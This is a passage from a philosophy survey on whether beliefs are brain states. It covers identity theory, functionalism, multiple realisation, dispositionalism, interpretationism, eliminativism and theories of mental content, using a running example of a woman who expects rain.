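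*Problems with Lewis' argument for the identity theory* (2012) objects that Lewis argues for a weak version of the claim about physical explanation and then relies on a stronger one. Even if scientists never need to mention a non-physical cause, there could still be one. Lewis had considered whether a non-physical state might accompany each brain state and share its effects. He replied that this would at best give people a second, non-physical experience alongside the physical one. A dualist who thinks that people have only non-physical experiences could not accept that. But the reply works only if it is already clear that a physical state fills the experience's causal role.

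### The role and its filler

"Ana's belief" can mean neural state N, which fills the role, or the property of being in some state or other that fills it. Lewis illustrates the difference with his socks. The colour of his socks is blue, but saying that a bus is the colour of his socks is not the same as saying that it is blue, since he might have bought red ones.

*Realizer functionalists*, such as Lewis, say that the belief is whatever state fills the role, while *role functionalists* say that it is the property of having a state that fills it. The two groups therefore disagree about whether Ana's belief is neural. Suppose Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, also expects rain, and a state of green slime in his head does for him what N does for Ana. A realizer functionalist says Ana's belief is neural and Rudolfo's is a state of slime, so they are in different states. A role functionalist says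 they share a belief that is neither neural nor made of slime. On this second view, Ana's belief can still be wholly physical, because the physical facts are enough to ensure that some state of hers fills the role.

Role functionalists can easily explain what Ana and Rudolfo have in common, but they have more trouble explaining why Ana's hand moves. If N is enough to move it, the property of having some state that fills the role seems to contribute nothing. This worry is behind Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument. Lewis agrees that such a property causes nothing. When meat cooks in a frying pan in Footscray, he says, it is absurd to add that it cooked because it was "either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora".

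He accepts that all believers share a property, which he calls "being in" the state to distinguish it from the state itself. He thinks that role functionalists have noticed the right properties but given them the wrong names. He says he has no idea whether he is a functionalist, because people use the word "functionalist" in conflicting ways. If he is right, the question of whether the belief is neural has two correct answers, depending on which property "belief" refers to.

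### Multiple realisation

Soft materialists think that the identity theory was wrong to match kinds of belief with kinds of neural state. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this in 1967. In his early work he compared the mind to a computer that follows a table of instructions, which gives the next state and the output for each state and input. Very different machines can follow the same table. Strappini, Martelli and colleagues report his suggestion that reptiles, birds and molluscs probably all feel pain although their nervous systems differ (*Empirical Evidence for Intraspecific Multiple Realization?*, 2020). If they do, pain is not identical with any one kind of neural state. Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to members of a single species, and even to one individual at different times, so the state that realises Ana's belief this morning may differ in kind from the one that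 realised the same belief last spring.

Lewis accepts that different creatures may realise a mental state differently, but denies that this refutes type identity. When he says that being unlocked is having the slots lined up, he means only locks of that kind; a lock that opens with a key works differently. In the same way, the belief that it will rain could be identical to a kind of neural state in humans only. This would still be an identity between types, because many people at many times could be in the same state. Butterfield and Gomes agree that this sort of identity theory is compatible with multiple realisation.

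This answer becomes weaker as the groups get smaller. Lewis allows that an identity might hold only for one species, or even one person. If each person needed a separate identity, a type identity would mean little more than that Ana tends to be in the same sort of neural state whenever she expects rain. Most soft materialists could accept that, so the disagreement depends partly on how much human brains differ.

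According to *Mad, Martian, but not mad Martian pain* (2004), functionalism cannot account for a madman whose pain has abnormal causes and effects, and the identity theory cannot account for a Martian whose pain consists of inflating cavities in his feet. Lewis accounts for both by asking which state typically fills the causal role of pain in creatures of that kind. But suppose a man is in state N, which clouds and forecasts never cause in him and which only makes him recite prime numbers. Lewis's approach seems to imply that he believes it will rain, because N is that belief in other people. This is harder to accept for belief than for pain, because the madman's pain may still hurt, but it is unclear what would make this man's state a belief about rain. Lewis himself says that, at some point, stories about mental states with such odd causes and effects stop making sense.

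Philosophers usually credit William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) with a different reply, that we should describe minds and brains at the same level of detail. Nobody thinks that an octopus's pain is exactly like a human's. If we describe pain loosely enough for both animals to have it, we should describe their brains equally loosely, and may then find that they share a neural state. If we describe the brains cell by cell, we should describe the pains in as much detail, and may find that they differ too. Strappini and colleagues note that people have used neuroscientific findings both for and against multiple realisation, depending on the level of detail.

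Laboratory practice gives this reply some support. Kistler points out in *The Material Mind* (2025) that neuroscientists study vision in macaques and cats, and some basic forms of learning in a sea slug called *Aplysia*, because they assume that humans share many of the same mechanisms. The success of this research suggests that they are right. However, people could share a mechanism for storing beliefs and still store the same belief in different ways.

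Lewis has an answer to small differences of this kind. He imagines two calculators that are alike except that a switch makes one store the digit it carries in register A and the other in register B. One can say that the same kind of state fills the role of carrying the digit in both machines, namely a state of whichever register the switch has selected. If human brains differ in a similarly orderly way, a more general description might pick out one kind of state in all of them. But a description as general as "whichever neurons do this job for this person" merely describes the role again.

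### The evidence from human brains

Strappini and colleagues looked for multiple realisation within the human species by studying *crowding*, which makes a letter hard to recognise when other letters are too close to it. At the centre of their gaze, people with normal vision can recognise letters that are only about 0.07 degrees of visual angle apart. The researchers compared several groups who need more space:

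| People tested | Spacing needed (degrees) |
|---|---|
| Two stroke patients | 0.175 on average |
| Two patients with posterior cortical atrophy, a variant of Alzheimer's disease | 1 and 1.8 |
| Six people with a lazy eye caused by a squint | 1.21 on average |
| A man who regained his sight after 51 years of blindness | 2.5 |
| Three students with normal vision, tested 4 degrees from the centre of their gaze | 1.28 on average |

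They argue that all these people have the same psychological property, because each recognises the letter once there is enough space around it, but that different parts of the brain realise that property. The stroke patients, for example, had damage to the visual cortex and were using parts of it that respond to the centre of gaze. The students had no damage and were using parts that respond to an area outside the centre.

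The evidence is too weak to establish this conclusion. The man who regained his sight needed about fourteen times as much space as the stroke patients, so the property is the same only if described loosely. The studies did not examine his brain or the brains of the people with a lazy eye. The researchers also admit that the patients might all be using what remains of the same network. A reductionist could reply to the evidence from the students that neurons in different parts of the same visual map are still of the same kind.

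Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett give the example of people with normal colour vision, whose eyes contain light-sensitive proteins that differ slightly from person to person. Strappini and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that these people see colours in exactly the same way, and that proteins in the eye are a long way from the neural states that the identity theory is about.

Aizawa and Gillett's example of memory is more relevant to belief. Neurons have tiny protrusions called dendritic spines, which may help to store memories. The spines change in size over hours or weeks, but a person may remember the same thing throughout. If Ana has believed for years that her cousin's farm is north of the town, the spines involved may differ from month to month, so at this level of detail many different neural states may have realised the same belief. But the overall pattern of connections between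 her neurons may have stayed much the same. Strappini and colleagues add that the changes in the spines might be unrelated to remembering.

None of these experiments tested whether two people who share a belief are in different kinds of neural state. Multiple realisation of beliefs within one species is still mainly a plausible guess, based on how differently people acquire the same belief and how much their brains change as they learn.

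### Davidson's argument from rationality

In 1970, Donald Davidson defended soft materialism from three claims about causes and laws, without comparing brains. First, mental events cause physical ones, as when Ana comes to believe that it will rain and this causes her hand to move. Second, if one event causes another, a strict law must cover them under some description. Third, no strict laws link mental kinds with physical kinds. So a strict law can cover Ana's mental event only under a physical description, which means it must be a physical event. But people who come to believe the same thing need not undergo the same kind of physical event. Davidson called this view *anomalous monism*, where "anomalous" means not covered by strict laws.

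The claim that no such laws exist is the most disputed. The usual reason for it, which Kistler gives, is that people attribute mental properties according to norms of rationality, and physical properties according to the norms of scientific explanation. If Ana says that it will rain but leaves her umbrella at home, her neighbour will try to make sense of this. Perhaps she wants to get wet, or was joking. He may revise his view of what she believes in light of everything else she does. A physiologist who records a neuron's firing doesn't revise the reading to fit norms of rationality.

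But even if two descriptions answer to different standards, that does not prove that no law connects them. A functionalist can make rationality part of the role, so that a state counts as the belief that it will rain only if it tends to combine with desires to produce actions that make sense. Neuroscientists could then look for the state that does this. Lewis's platitudes describe only what people tend to do, so his argument needs no strict laws. A follower of Davidson might reply that in a difficult case, we would decide what Ana believes by asking what makes most sense of her, even if the answer conflicted with her neural state. If so, no identity between belief and neural state would hold without exception.

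Kistler, who defends a form of reductive materialism, raises a further problem for those who deny that laws connect mental properties with physical ones. If they are right, and causation depends on laws, it is hard to see how Ana's state being a belief about rain could affect what her hand does.

### Common sense and cognitive science

Lewis, an *analytic functionalist*, takes the causal role of belief from common sense. He uses only platitudes that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows, because he wants to capture what people mean by "belief". Psychofunctionalists such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take the role from cognitive psychology instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on functionalism gives an example from Fodor, where a psychologist explains forgetting by supposing that memory traces decay and that stress affects the decay. Any neural process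 that behaves this way counts as the decay of a memory trace, even though the idea of such decay isn't part of common sense.

Both kinds of functionalist can use Ramsey sentences, but they start from different theories and may disagree about who has beliefs. Suppose psychologists define belief partly by people's tendency to change their beliefs to avoid feeling bad about themselves, as in the experiment with the $1 payment. If Rudolfo took the dollar, told others that the dull task was fun and still found it dull, he might not have beliefs under that definition, however well he understood tax law. The philosopher Ned Block calls theories that exclude such creatures "chauvinistic". He thinks common-sense theories include too much, since even the economy of Bolivia might have states that fit the platitudes. John Searle's Chinese room raises a similar doubt about computer programs. Analytic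 functionalists can reply that people know more about belief than they can list at once, and that careful questioning would bring out platitudes that an economy does not satisfy.

Analytic functionalists also have an answer to an old objection by Max Black. He argued that because "pain" and "activity in C-fibres" differ in meaning, they can refer to the same state only if they pick it out by different properties, and the property that goes with "pain" appears to be non-physical. The same could be said of "belief". An analytic functionalist replies that the word picks out a state by its causes and effects, and describing these requires no specifically mental property. A psychofunctionalist who isn't trying to say what "belief" means cannot give this answer so easily.

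If psychologists' theories depart too far from common sense, they may no longer be about belief. Lewis makes a similar complaint about philosophers who defend the language of thought as a purely scientific hypothesis. He says "belief" is a word from common-sense psychology, so they cannot abandon common sense and still appeal to what people would say about particular cases. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are more consistent than the philosophers Lewis criticises, since they accept that their theory conflicts with everyday judgments.

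He also thinks that common sense leaves open whether there are single beliefs. A piece torn from a page of writing can state only that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, but a piece of a map that shows this will also show something else, such as the shapes of the two suburbs. If people's beliefs are like a map, he says, then "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", like "the blues" or "the shivers". Ana would have a single system of belief that represents, among other things, that it will rain. The system could be a state of her brain and could cause her to take her umbrella, but no separate state N would be her belief about rain.

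## Belief without matching brain states

Ana may believe it will rain even if no separate state of her brain is that belief. Dispositionalists think this can be true because of how she acts, reasons and feels, and interpretationists think it can be true because of how other people can best make sense of her. But eliminativists think that if nothing in her head corresponds to the word "belief", she has no beliefs.

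### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In 1949 Gilbert Ryle wrote that people who believe the ice is dangerously thin tell themselves and others so, but also skate warily, shudder and imagine disasters. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, builds on this passage and sorts the dispositions that make up a belief into three groups. In Ana's case they would include:

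- *Behavioural:* she tends to say that it will rain if someone asks, and to take an umbrella.
- *Phenomenal:* she tends to have certain experiences, such as saying "it's going to rain" silently to herself, or feeling surprised if the day stays dry.
- *Cognitive:* she tends to draw conclusions, such as that the match will be off, and to form plans that fit them.

He calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its *dispositional stereotype*. Ana can believe that it will rain without having every disposition in the stereotype, just as a tiger with three legs is still a tiger, though not a stereotypical one. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Even feeling agreement with a sentence is not enough, because people sometimes agree with sentences they don't understand.

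The dispositions also hold only if nothing interferes. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge but not tell a thirsty guest, because he is stingy or because his voice would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel says that such circumstances excuse Joe, so his silence doesn't count against the belief. He offers no rule for deciding what counts as an excuse, but replies that scientists manage without one too when they say, for example, that rivers wear away the outer bank of a bend unless the river is frozen or something else prevents it. Real excuses are limited to special circumstances, so even a determined defender can't use them to explain away every failure. When the guest leaves, Joe goes back to behaving like a man with beer in his fridge.

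Geach objected to behaviourism on the grounds that no belief has typical behaviour of its own. This does little to weaken Schwitzgebel's account of belief. Schwitzgebel agrees that nobody can replace all talk of the mind with talk of behaviour. In 2002 he wanted only to say when a person has a particular belief, so he could mention her other beliefs and desires without arguing in a circle.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel goes further and defends *superficialism*, the view that facts near the surface entirely determine what someone believes. He counts inner speech and feelings as part of the surface, but not neurons or the low-level organisation of the mind. He adds that superficialism requires more than supervenience. A representationalist might agree that two people never differ in their beliefs without differing in their dispositions,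 but a superficialist says that believing is just having the dispositions.

He extends his comparison of belief with personality traits to creatures unlike us. Any creature with an extravert's dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever was in its head, and he thinks the same is true of belief. He imagines an alien that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees and recoils in horror. It would never buy a pair, except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most people would say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous, even if its insides were as different from ours as possible. Conversely, a creature with a human-like brain but none of these reactions would not seem to have the belief.

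Someone might reserve "belief" for creatures with our architecture and say that the alien only "schmelieves" that the dungarees are hideous. Schwitzgebel replies that we would then need a third word for what believers and schmelievers share, and that we would use this word most, because we usually care about what others will do, think and feel. This is a good argument for having a word for the pattern they share, but psychologists may also want a word for whatever produces that pattern in human beings.

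### Belief as what an interpreter finds

Interpretationists start from the person who attributes the belief. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. A physiologist who works out Ana's movements from her nerve signals takes the *physical stance*. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven because that is what it is for takes the *design stance*. Ana's neighbour takes the *intentional stance*:

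1. He treats Ana as a rational agent.
2. He works out what she ought to believe, given what she has seen and heard.
3. He works out what she ought to want, given her needs.
4. He predicts that she will do what best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

Dennett held that a believer is anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail. In one of his examples, a designer of chess programs criticised a rival program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. The description helped to predict how the rival program would play, although its code stated no such rule. Dennett thought such descriptions pick out a "real pattern" and are not fictions. Schwitzgebel borrows the phrase for his own view in *industrial grade realism about beliefs* (2019).

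Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language or beliefs and has to work out both together. If Ana says "va a llover" whenever the clouds darken, the interpreter must assume that she is usually right about the weather to conclude that she means it is going to rain. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. He thought it was necessary for interpretation, because a creature whose beliefs made no sense by the interpreter's standards would not count as having beliefs.

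Davidson and Dennett both accepted that interpretation is to some extent *indeterminate*. Suppose Ana says "a shower is coming" and takes her umbrella on a misty morning. One interpreter decides she expects rain. Another decides she expects only mist, uses "shower" to mean mist, and hates getting even slightly damp. If each can adjust the rest of the story to fit everything Ana does and would do, then on this view no further fact makes one of them right. Davidson compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought two interpretations could disagree more seriously, and even predict different things about Ana, without either being the one correct account of her beliefs.

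Fodor could not accept this. If Ana's belief box contained IT WILL RAIN, that sentence would settle what she believes, provided that something fixed its meaning. Indeterminacy is therefore a drawback of denying that there is a matching state. Crane (2015), in *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains*, suggests a way to make this drawback seem less serious. He treats the contents that scientists attribute to a brain as parts of a model, and extends the idea to beliefs. Physicists use frictionless planes to understand real slopes, although no real slope is frictionless. Similarly, a neuroscientist may say that the brain uses the rule that light comes from above, because this explains why a picture of hollows looks like bumps when turned upside down. The rule need not be written anywhere in the brain. If attributing a belief to Ana is also modelling, it is less surprising that two models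 might fit her equally well.

Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, defends a version of interpretationism on which belief depends on both the believer and those who attribute beliefs. He compares believing something to being nutritious. Wood is nutritious for termites but not for people, so nobody could tell whether it is nutritious by studying the wood alone. He argues that different brain states can realise the same belief, and that the same brain state can accompany different beliefs in different surroundings. He allows that cognitive scientists may discover inner states that they call beliefs, but therefore denies that these are what people attribute to one another every day.

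Curry concludes that there would be no believers if there were no one to attribute beliefs. This is hard to accept, since a wolf could presumably expect to find deer in a valley long before any creature thought about what wolves expect. An interpretationist can avoid the problem by requiring only that an interpreter *could* make sense of the wolf's behaviour.

### Baker's case against the Standard View

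Ana took her umbrella because she believed that it would rain. Many philosophers think this "because" is the best reason to look for the belief in her brain. In *Belief without reification*, a chapter of her 1995 book *Explaining Attitudes*, Lynne Rudder Baker opposes what she calls the *Standard View*, which holds that beliefs, if there are any, are particular brain states or are constituted or realised by them. Baker notes that reductive and nonreductive materialists share this view with eliminativists, who deny that the brain contains states of the right sort. In another chapter, *Practical Realism writ large*, she adds that the view seems inevitable only to people who think science determines what we can know to be real.

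She thinks that its defenders have too narrow an idea of causal explanation. Her own test is roughly that one thing causally explains another if the second would not have happened without the first and, in the circumstances, was bound to happen given the first. Ana's belief passes this test because she would have left the umbrella at home if she hadn't expected rain and, since she did expect it and wanted to stay dry, she was bound to take it. People can establish this without examining her brain. They explain many other things in the same way. For example, they say that a shop refused a man's card because his account was overdrawn, even though being overdrawn is not a state of the card or of the man.

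Baker's alternative, *Practical Realism*, is that believing something is an irreducible fact about a whole person. Ana believes that it will rain, for example, if and only if certain statements about what she would do, say or think in various circumstances are true. Her brain has to work properly for those statements to be true, just as a runner's heart has to work properly for her to win a race, but the belief is no more a part of Ana's brain than the victory is a part of the runner's heart.

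Von Eckardt and Poland (2000), in *In Defense of the Standard View*, reply with a version of the argument that Baker rejects. In outline, the argument is:

1. Beliefs causally explain behaviour.
2. Beliefs could not causally explain behaviour unless brain states were identical to them, constituted them or realised them.
3. So brain states are identical to people's beliefs, constitute them or realise them.

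Baker objects that the second premise depends on the narrow idea of causal explanation, and that it is false whether or not the Standard View is true. Von Eckardt and Poland think that both objections fail. They also support their argument with physicalism instead of a reductive idea of explanation, so the first objection no longer applies. They maintain that Baker's objections to materialism do not count against physicalism as they understand it.

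Adding physicalism makes the argument stronger, because Baker must then explain how a fact about a person can affect the movement of a physical hand. But physicalism alone doesn't establish the Standard View. It implies that something physical makes it true that Ana believes it will rain, but this could be the organisation of her whole brain, together with her history and surroundings. Her belief would then be like the horsepower in Place's comparison, wholly physical but not a separate part. To show that a *particular* brain state realises Ana's belief about rain, we would also have to show that her brain handles this belief separately from her others. Physicalists can disagree about whether it does, because that is a question about how brains work.

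Baker's test also has a weakness, because something can pass it without being a cause. If a barometer falls whenever a storm is on its way, then in the circumstances there would have been no storm without the fall, and given the fall, a storm was bound to come, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Someone who suspects that Ana's belief merely accompanies the real causes in her brain will want a test that distinguishes causes from what accompanies them.

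### People who half believe

Schwitzgebel describes a man who argues that women and men are intellectually equal, yet is surprised when a woman says something intelligent. Philosophers known as intellectualists say that when people's words conflict with their reactions, they believe what they sincerely affirm. The man would then believe in equality and have some bad habits. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne agrees that either speech or action, but not both, can be part of what belief is, but argues against giving speech priority.

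Schwitzgebel holds that the man is in between believing and not believing in equality, because he has many of the dispositions stereotypical of that belief and lacks many others. How to describe him depends on why someone asks. "He believes in it" is accurate enough for a debating society that needs a speaker in favour of equality, but it would mislead a woman who wants to know whether he will take her seriously as a colleague.

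Schwitzgebel's example of Geraldine makes it difficult to say that such people change their minds from moment to moment. Over lunch, she sincerely denies to her friends that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but she is suspicious when he comes home at two in the morning with red eyes. If she believes one thing at lunch and another at night, it is unclear what she believes in between, when she is at work and not thinking about him. Schwitzgebel holds that once someone has described all her dispositions, there is nothing more to find out about what she believes.

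Interpretationists can reach a similar conclusion. The intentional stance works by assuming that people are rational, so it may give no definite answer when someone's behaviour isn't rational.

This describes such people more naturally than saying they have two contrary beliefs, but it does not explain why the man is surprised. If psychologists found a kind of training that stopped his surprise but left his opinions unchanged, this would be evidence for the separate memory stores that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose. Schwitzgebel could accept the finding as an explanation of the man's mixed dispositions, and would deny only that it showed what the man had really believed.

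### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that challenges definitions of the mind based on outward behaviour. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with everything said so far and prints the next line. Its replies are always sensible, but the only intelligence behind them is that of the programmers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. Similarly, if someone told the machine about dark clouds and it answered "take an umbrella", few people would say that it believed rain was coming.

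Nobody could build such a machine. If a person could sensibly make any of 1,000 remarks at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns would need 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, stored replies, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This does not answer Block's objection, because superficialism is a claim about what belief *is*, which should hold for imaginary cases too. Schwitzgebel acknowledges this when he considers a solid balsa wood figure that behaves exactly like a person. He says that views based on behaviour alone, in which he includes Dennett's and Davidson's, imply that the figure would have beliefs.

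His own account gives a different answer for the machine. If the machine has no experiences, it lacks the phenomenal dispositions, so at best it is an in-between case. He proposes a separate term, "belief*", for machines that only behave like believers. However, this seems to be the right answer for the wrong reason. Block's complaint was that the machine merely looks up what to say, and this would still apply if the machine felt something with each answer. The cognitive dispositions do not obviously exclude the machine either. Telling it that clouds are gathering moves it to a part of the table where it will later answer as if it had inferred that rain was likely.

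The simplest repair is to allow that internal structure matters a little. One could require that a believer use the same information for many purposes through some shared process, so that learning about the clouds affects what she says, where she goes and what she packs. A lookup table fails this test because its entries are separate, whereas a network could pass it without having a distinct state for each belief. But a superficialist who adds this requirement has given up the claim that architecture never matters.

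### The case for eliminativism

Like Baker, eliminativists doubt that neuroscientists will find a state for each belief, but they draw a more drastic conclusion. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, gives the best-known argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. "Belief" and "desire" are terms in a common-sense theory of behaviour, *folk psychology*.
2. Folk psychology is probably not just incomplete but radically false.
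3. When a theory is radically false, the things that only it describes do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston.
4. So there are probably no beliefs or desires.

To support the first premise, Churchland points out that people explain one another using rough laws. One is that anyone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, will believe that *q*, barring confusion or distraction. He compares this with the law that a body of mass *m* under a force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. He thinks the two laws are the same sort of thing, except that the physical one relates numbers and the psychological one relates propositions.

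He supports the second premise in three ways. Folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how someone catches a ball on the run. It has barely improved since Sophocles, and people now use it to explain fewer things, since they no longer explain the wind by its anger. Finally, it has no clear connection with the rest of science, whereas physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together.

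The complaint about sleep is weak, because people don't use the idea of belief to explain sleep, and a theory is not false because it leaves some things out. The lack of progress is more worrying, though people may have kept the theory because it predicts everyday behaviour so well, as Churchland admits. His third complaint has gained some support from brain imaging. Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, describes the left posterior lateral fusiform, an area that is active when people read words, process what animals look like, or handle information from sight and touch. Many brain areas have several functions, and many functions involve more than one area. So even a familiar activity like reading has no single place in the brain, and there is less reason to expect one for the belief that it will rain.

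But Dewhurst argues that this threatens folk psychology only if it is meant to describe mechanisms in the brain. He thinks it describes how whole people behave, at a coarser grain. When Ana's neighbour says that she expects rain, he is making no claim about her fusiform area.

Stephen Stich's 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* offers another reason for the second premise. Common sense assumes that the same state makes Ana say that it will rain and makes her take her umbrella. Stich thought psychologists might find that one system produces what people say about themselves and another controls much of what they do. If so, no state would have both effects, as common sense assumes a belief does. On most subjects, everyone would then be like the man who affirms equality.

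Stich later changed his mind because of the third premise. According to Dewhurst, Stich came to accept the philosopher William Lycan's worry about how words refer. If a word refers to whatever caused people to start using it, people can talk about a thing while being badly wrong about it, as ancient astronomers did with the stars. *Mental attitudes and common sense psychology* (1988) traces the premise to the idea that common-sense theory defines what counts as mental, so that nothing is mental if the theory is false. But Lewis's version allows for some false platitudes, so a few mistakes in folk psychology would not show that nothing is mental.

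### Does eliminativism refute itself?

Critics often say that nobody can coherently claim that there are no beliefs. They argue that a string of sounds means something only if it expresses a speaker's belief and her intention to communicate. If eliminativism is true, no one has beliefs or intentions, so the sentence "there are no beliefs" is meaningless and cannot be true.

Churchland answers with a parallel that he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, someone might have argued that it was absurd to deny the existence of vital spirit, the substance that supposedly made things alive. If the denial were true, the person making it would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and his statement would be meaningless. This argument assumes the theory that the denier rejects. The charge against eliminativism likewise assumes that meaning depends on belief, a theory of meaning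 that an eliminativist will also reject.

This is a good reply to the charge of contradiction. But people could comfortably give up vital spirit because biologists eventually explained life without it, and eliminativists have no comparable explanation of what it is to assert something. Churchland offers a speculative sketch of one. He imagines a future science in which a person's inner states are like solids in four or five dimensions, and a sentence she confidently accepts is like a one-dimensional shadow of such a solid. Even in his story, the sentences carry information about the inner states behind them. If those states in turn carry information about the weather, then Ana's brain still has states that are about rain, and he has eliminated only the idea that they are structured like sentences.

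### How much common sense asks of the brain

Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, accept that folk psychology is a theory and that any theory can be radically wrong, as this one is about the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs or desires. But they take it to be a purely functional theory, which requires only that something in a person does certain jobs. On this view, we have unusually strong evidence that it is true of human beings. Ana looks at the sky, answers questions, draws conclusions and takes her umbrella, and she does thousands of other things every day that fit the theory. To show that nothing in her does these jobs, we would have to discover something extraordinary, such as a lookup table in her skull or a radio receiver through which somebody else controlled her.

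Churchland had tried to block this kind of defence in advance. He imagined an alchemist who says that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state that consists in being shiny, melting when heated, and so on. Chemists could never refute him, since some things really are shiny and melt. Churchland concluded that one could rescue any bad theory this way. But the alchemist succeeds only by claiming much less than earlier alchemists, who thought that a spirit in the metal made it shine. So the dispute depends on whether people talking about beliefs in the ordinary way are also making claims about hidden causes in the head.

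William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that common sense treats beliefs as separate states, any one of which may cause an action while the others play no part. They said that no such states would exist if the brain turned out to be a network that stored all its information in the same connections. Krzysztof Posłajko, whose 2024 book Schwitzgebel discusses, agrees that the ordinary idea of belief involves stored inner causes, but thinks that people can still say true things about beliefs even if no such causes exist.

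Schwitzgebel suspects that common sense gives some support to both sides. He denies that the word "because" commits anyone to inner causes, since a glass may break because it was fragile, and a curve may get steeper because its equation is exponential. *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* offers another explanation of why beliefs seem to be separate items. People understand one another as wholes, but they have to describe what someone thinks one sentence at a time. Philosophers then mistake the divisions between the sentences for divisions in the mind. If this is right, finding no separate states in the brain would show that some philosophers were wrong, but hardly anyone else.

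### What the brain still has to do

Most of these views are compatible with materialism. Eliminativists are materialists who think there are no beliefs. On Dennett's view, the physical facts fix every pattern an interpreter could find in Ana's behaviour. Davidson went further and held that her coming to believe that it will rain was itself a physical event, although only interpretation makes it a case of coming to believe. Baker calls believing an irreducible fact, but the physical facts about Ana and her community might still guarantee it.

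A materialist can rely less on Schwitzgebel's view. He wrote in 2002 that he had no materialist agenda, and he counts feelings among the things that make up a belief. If Ana's belief about rain includes a readiness to feel surprised on a dry morning, and feelings are not physical, then part of having that belief is not physical either. An argument that conscious experience is immaterial would then bear on belief too, even a belief she holds while asleep.

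None of these views requires a neural state for each belief, but they do not rule one out. In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel wrote that he would give up dispositionalism if scientists found the structure that people have when they believe, for example, that their daughter is at school. It is not clear that he should, because if belief is like extraversion, such a discovery would show how human brains produce the pattern, and the pattern would still be the belief.

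## How a neural state can be about something

Suppose neuroscientists found the neural state that makes Ana reach for her umbrella. They could describe its cells, its connections and its effects on her arm without explaining why it is about rain. The sign "%" means per cent because people agree to use it that way, but nobody agreed on what Ana's neurons would stand for, and nobody reads them. If they carry content, it must be *original* content, which does not come from anyone's interpretation.

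Roderick Chisholm doubted that a physical relation could supply such content, because the sun can shine on a garden only if the garden exists, whereas Ana can expect rain that never falls and a child can hope to meet a unicorn. The usual reply is that a thought of a unicorn can be made of simpler thoughts, of a horse and a horn, which stand for real things. This reply helps only if some simple physical states are already about things.

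Philosophers often test their theories on the example of a frog. When something small and dark moves past the frog, a state S occurs in its visual system and it shoots out its tongue. In the frog's pond, such things are usually flies, but S also occurs when an experimenter throws a small dark pellet, and the frog snaps at that too. The frog has made a mistake if S means "fly" or "food", but not if S means "something small, dark and moving". A naturalistic theory has to determine which meaning is right without relying on facts about what anything means. It also has to allow for error, since Ana's belief about the rain may be false.

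### Causes and information

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both cause S, so S means "fly or pellet", and the frog is right both times. No creature could ever be wrong, because the cause of any apparent mistake would become part of the content. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because the theory produces contents joined by "or". The problem also arises when no one makes a mistake. A window full of umbrellas may make Ana think of rain, but her thought doesn't mean "rain or umbrellas".

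One response is to count only causes that operate in normal conditions, which excludes drugs, electrodes and fog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that this does not exclude the image on the retina, which helps to cause our perceptions even in perfect light. It also does not exclude the pellet, which looks like a fly to the frog even on a clear day.

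Fred Dretske based his account on information. He said that a state R *indicates* that C is the case if and only if C is the case and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. If squirrels started to press them, a ring would no longer indicate this. Since a state can't indicate something that isn't so, Dretske allowed for error by adding that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. If S became part of the frog's equipment because it indicated flies, then S fails to perform its function when a pellet triggers it, and the frog is mistaken.

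But if every small, dark, moving thing in the pond is a fly, S indicates small, dark, moving things just as reliably as it indicates flies. It also indicates a certain pattern of light on the frog's retina. Dretske saw the same difficulty in bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which guide them down to low-oxygen mud. A bar magnet can lure them up to their deaths. This is an error if the function of the tiny magnets is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field.

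The *distality problem* is to explain why a state represents a distant object rather than the signals that reach the creature from it. Roche and Sober stress in *Disjunction and Distality* that a theory must solve this problem and the disjunction problem together.

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature can represent a distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. If a frog could learn to recognise flies by their buzz, their smell and so on, there would be no fixed list of signals for its state to represent instead. Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete once the creature dies. A more serious problem is that a frog born with its detector, and unable to learn others, would represent nothing definite. Dretske later seems to have stopped requiring this ability to learn for content in general.

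Fodor's own solution was *asymmetric dependence*. Suppose a neighbour's hose sprays Ana's window and she thinks it is raining. Fodor would say that her thought means rain, and not spray, if two things are true:

- If rain did not cause such thoughts, spray would not cause them either.
- If spray did not cause them, rain still would.

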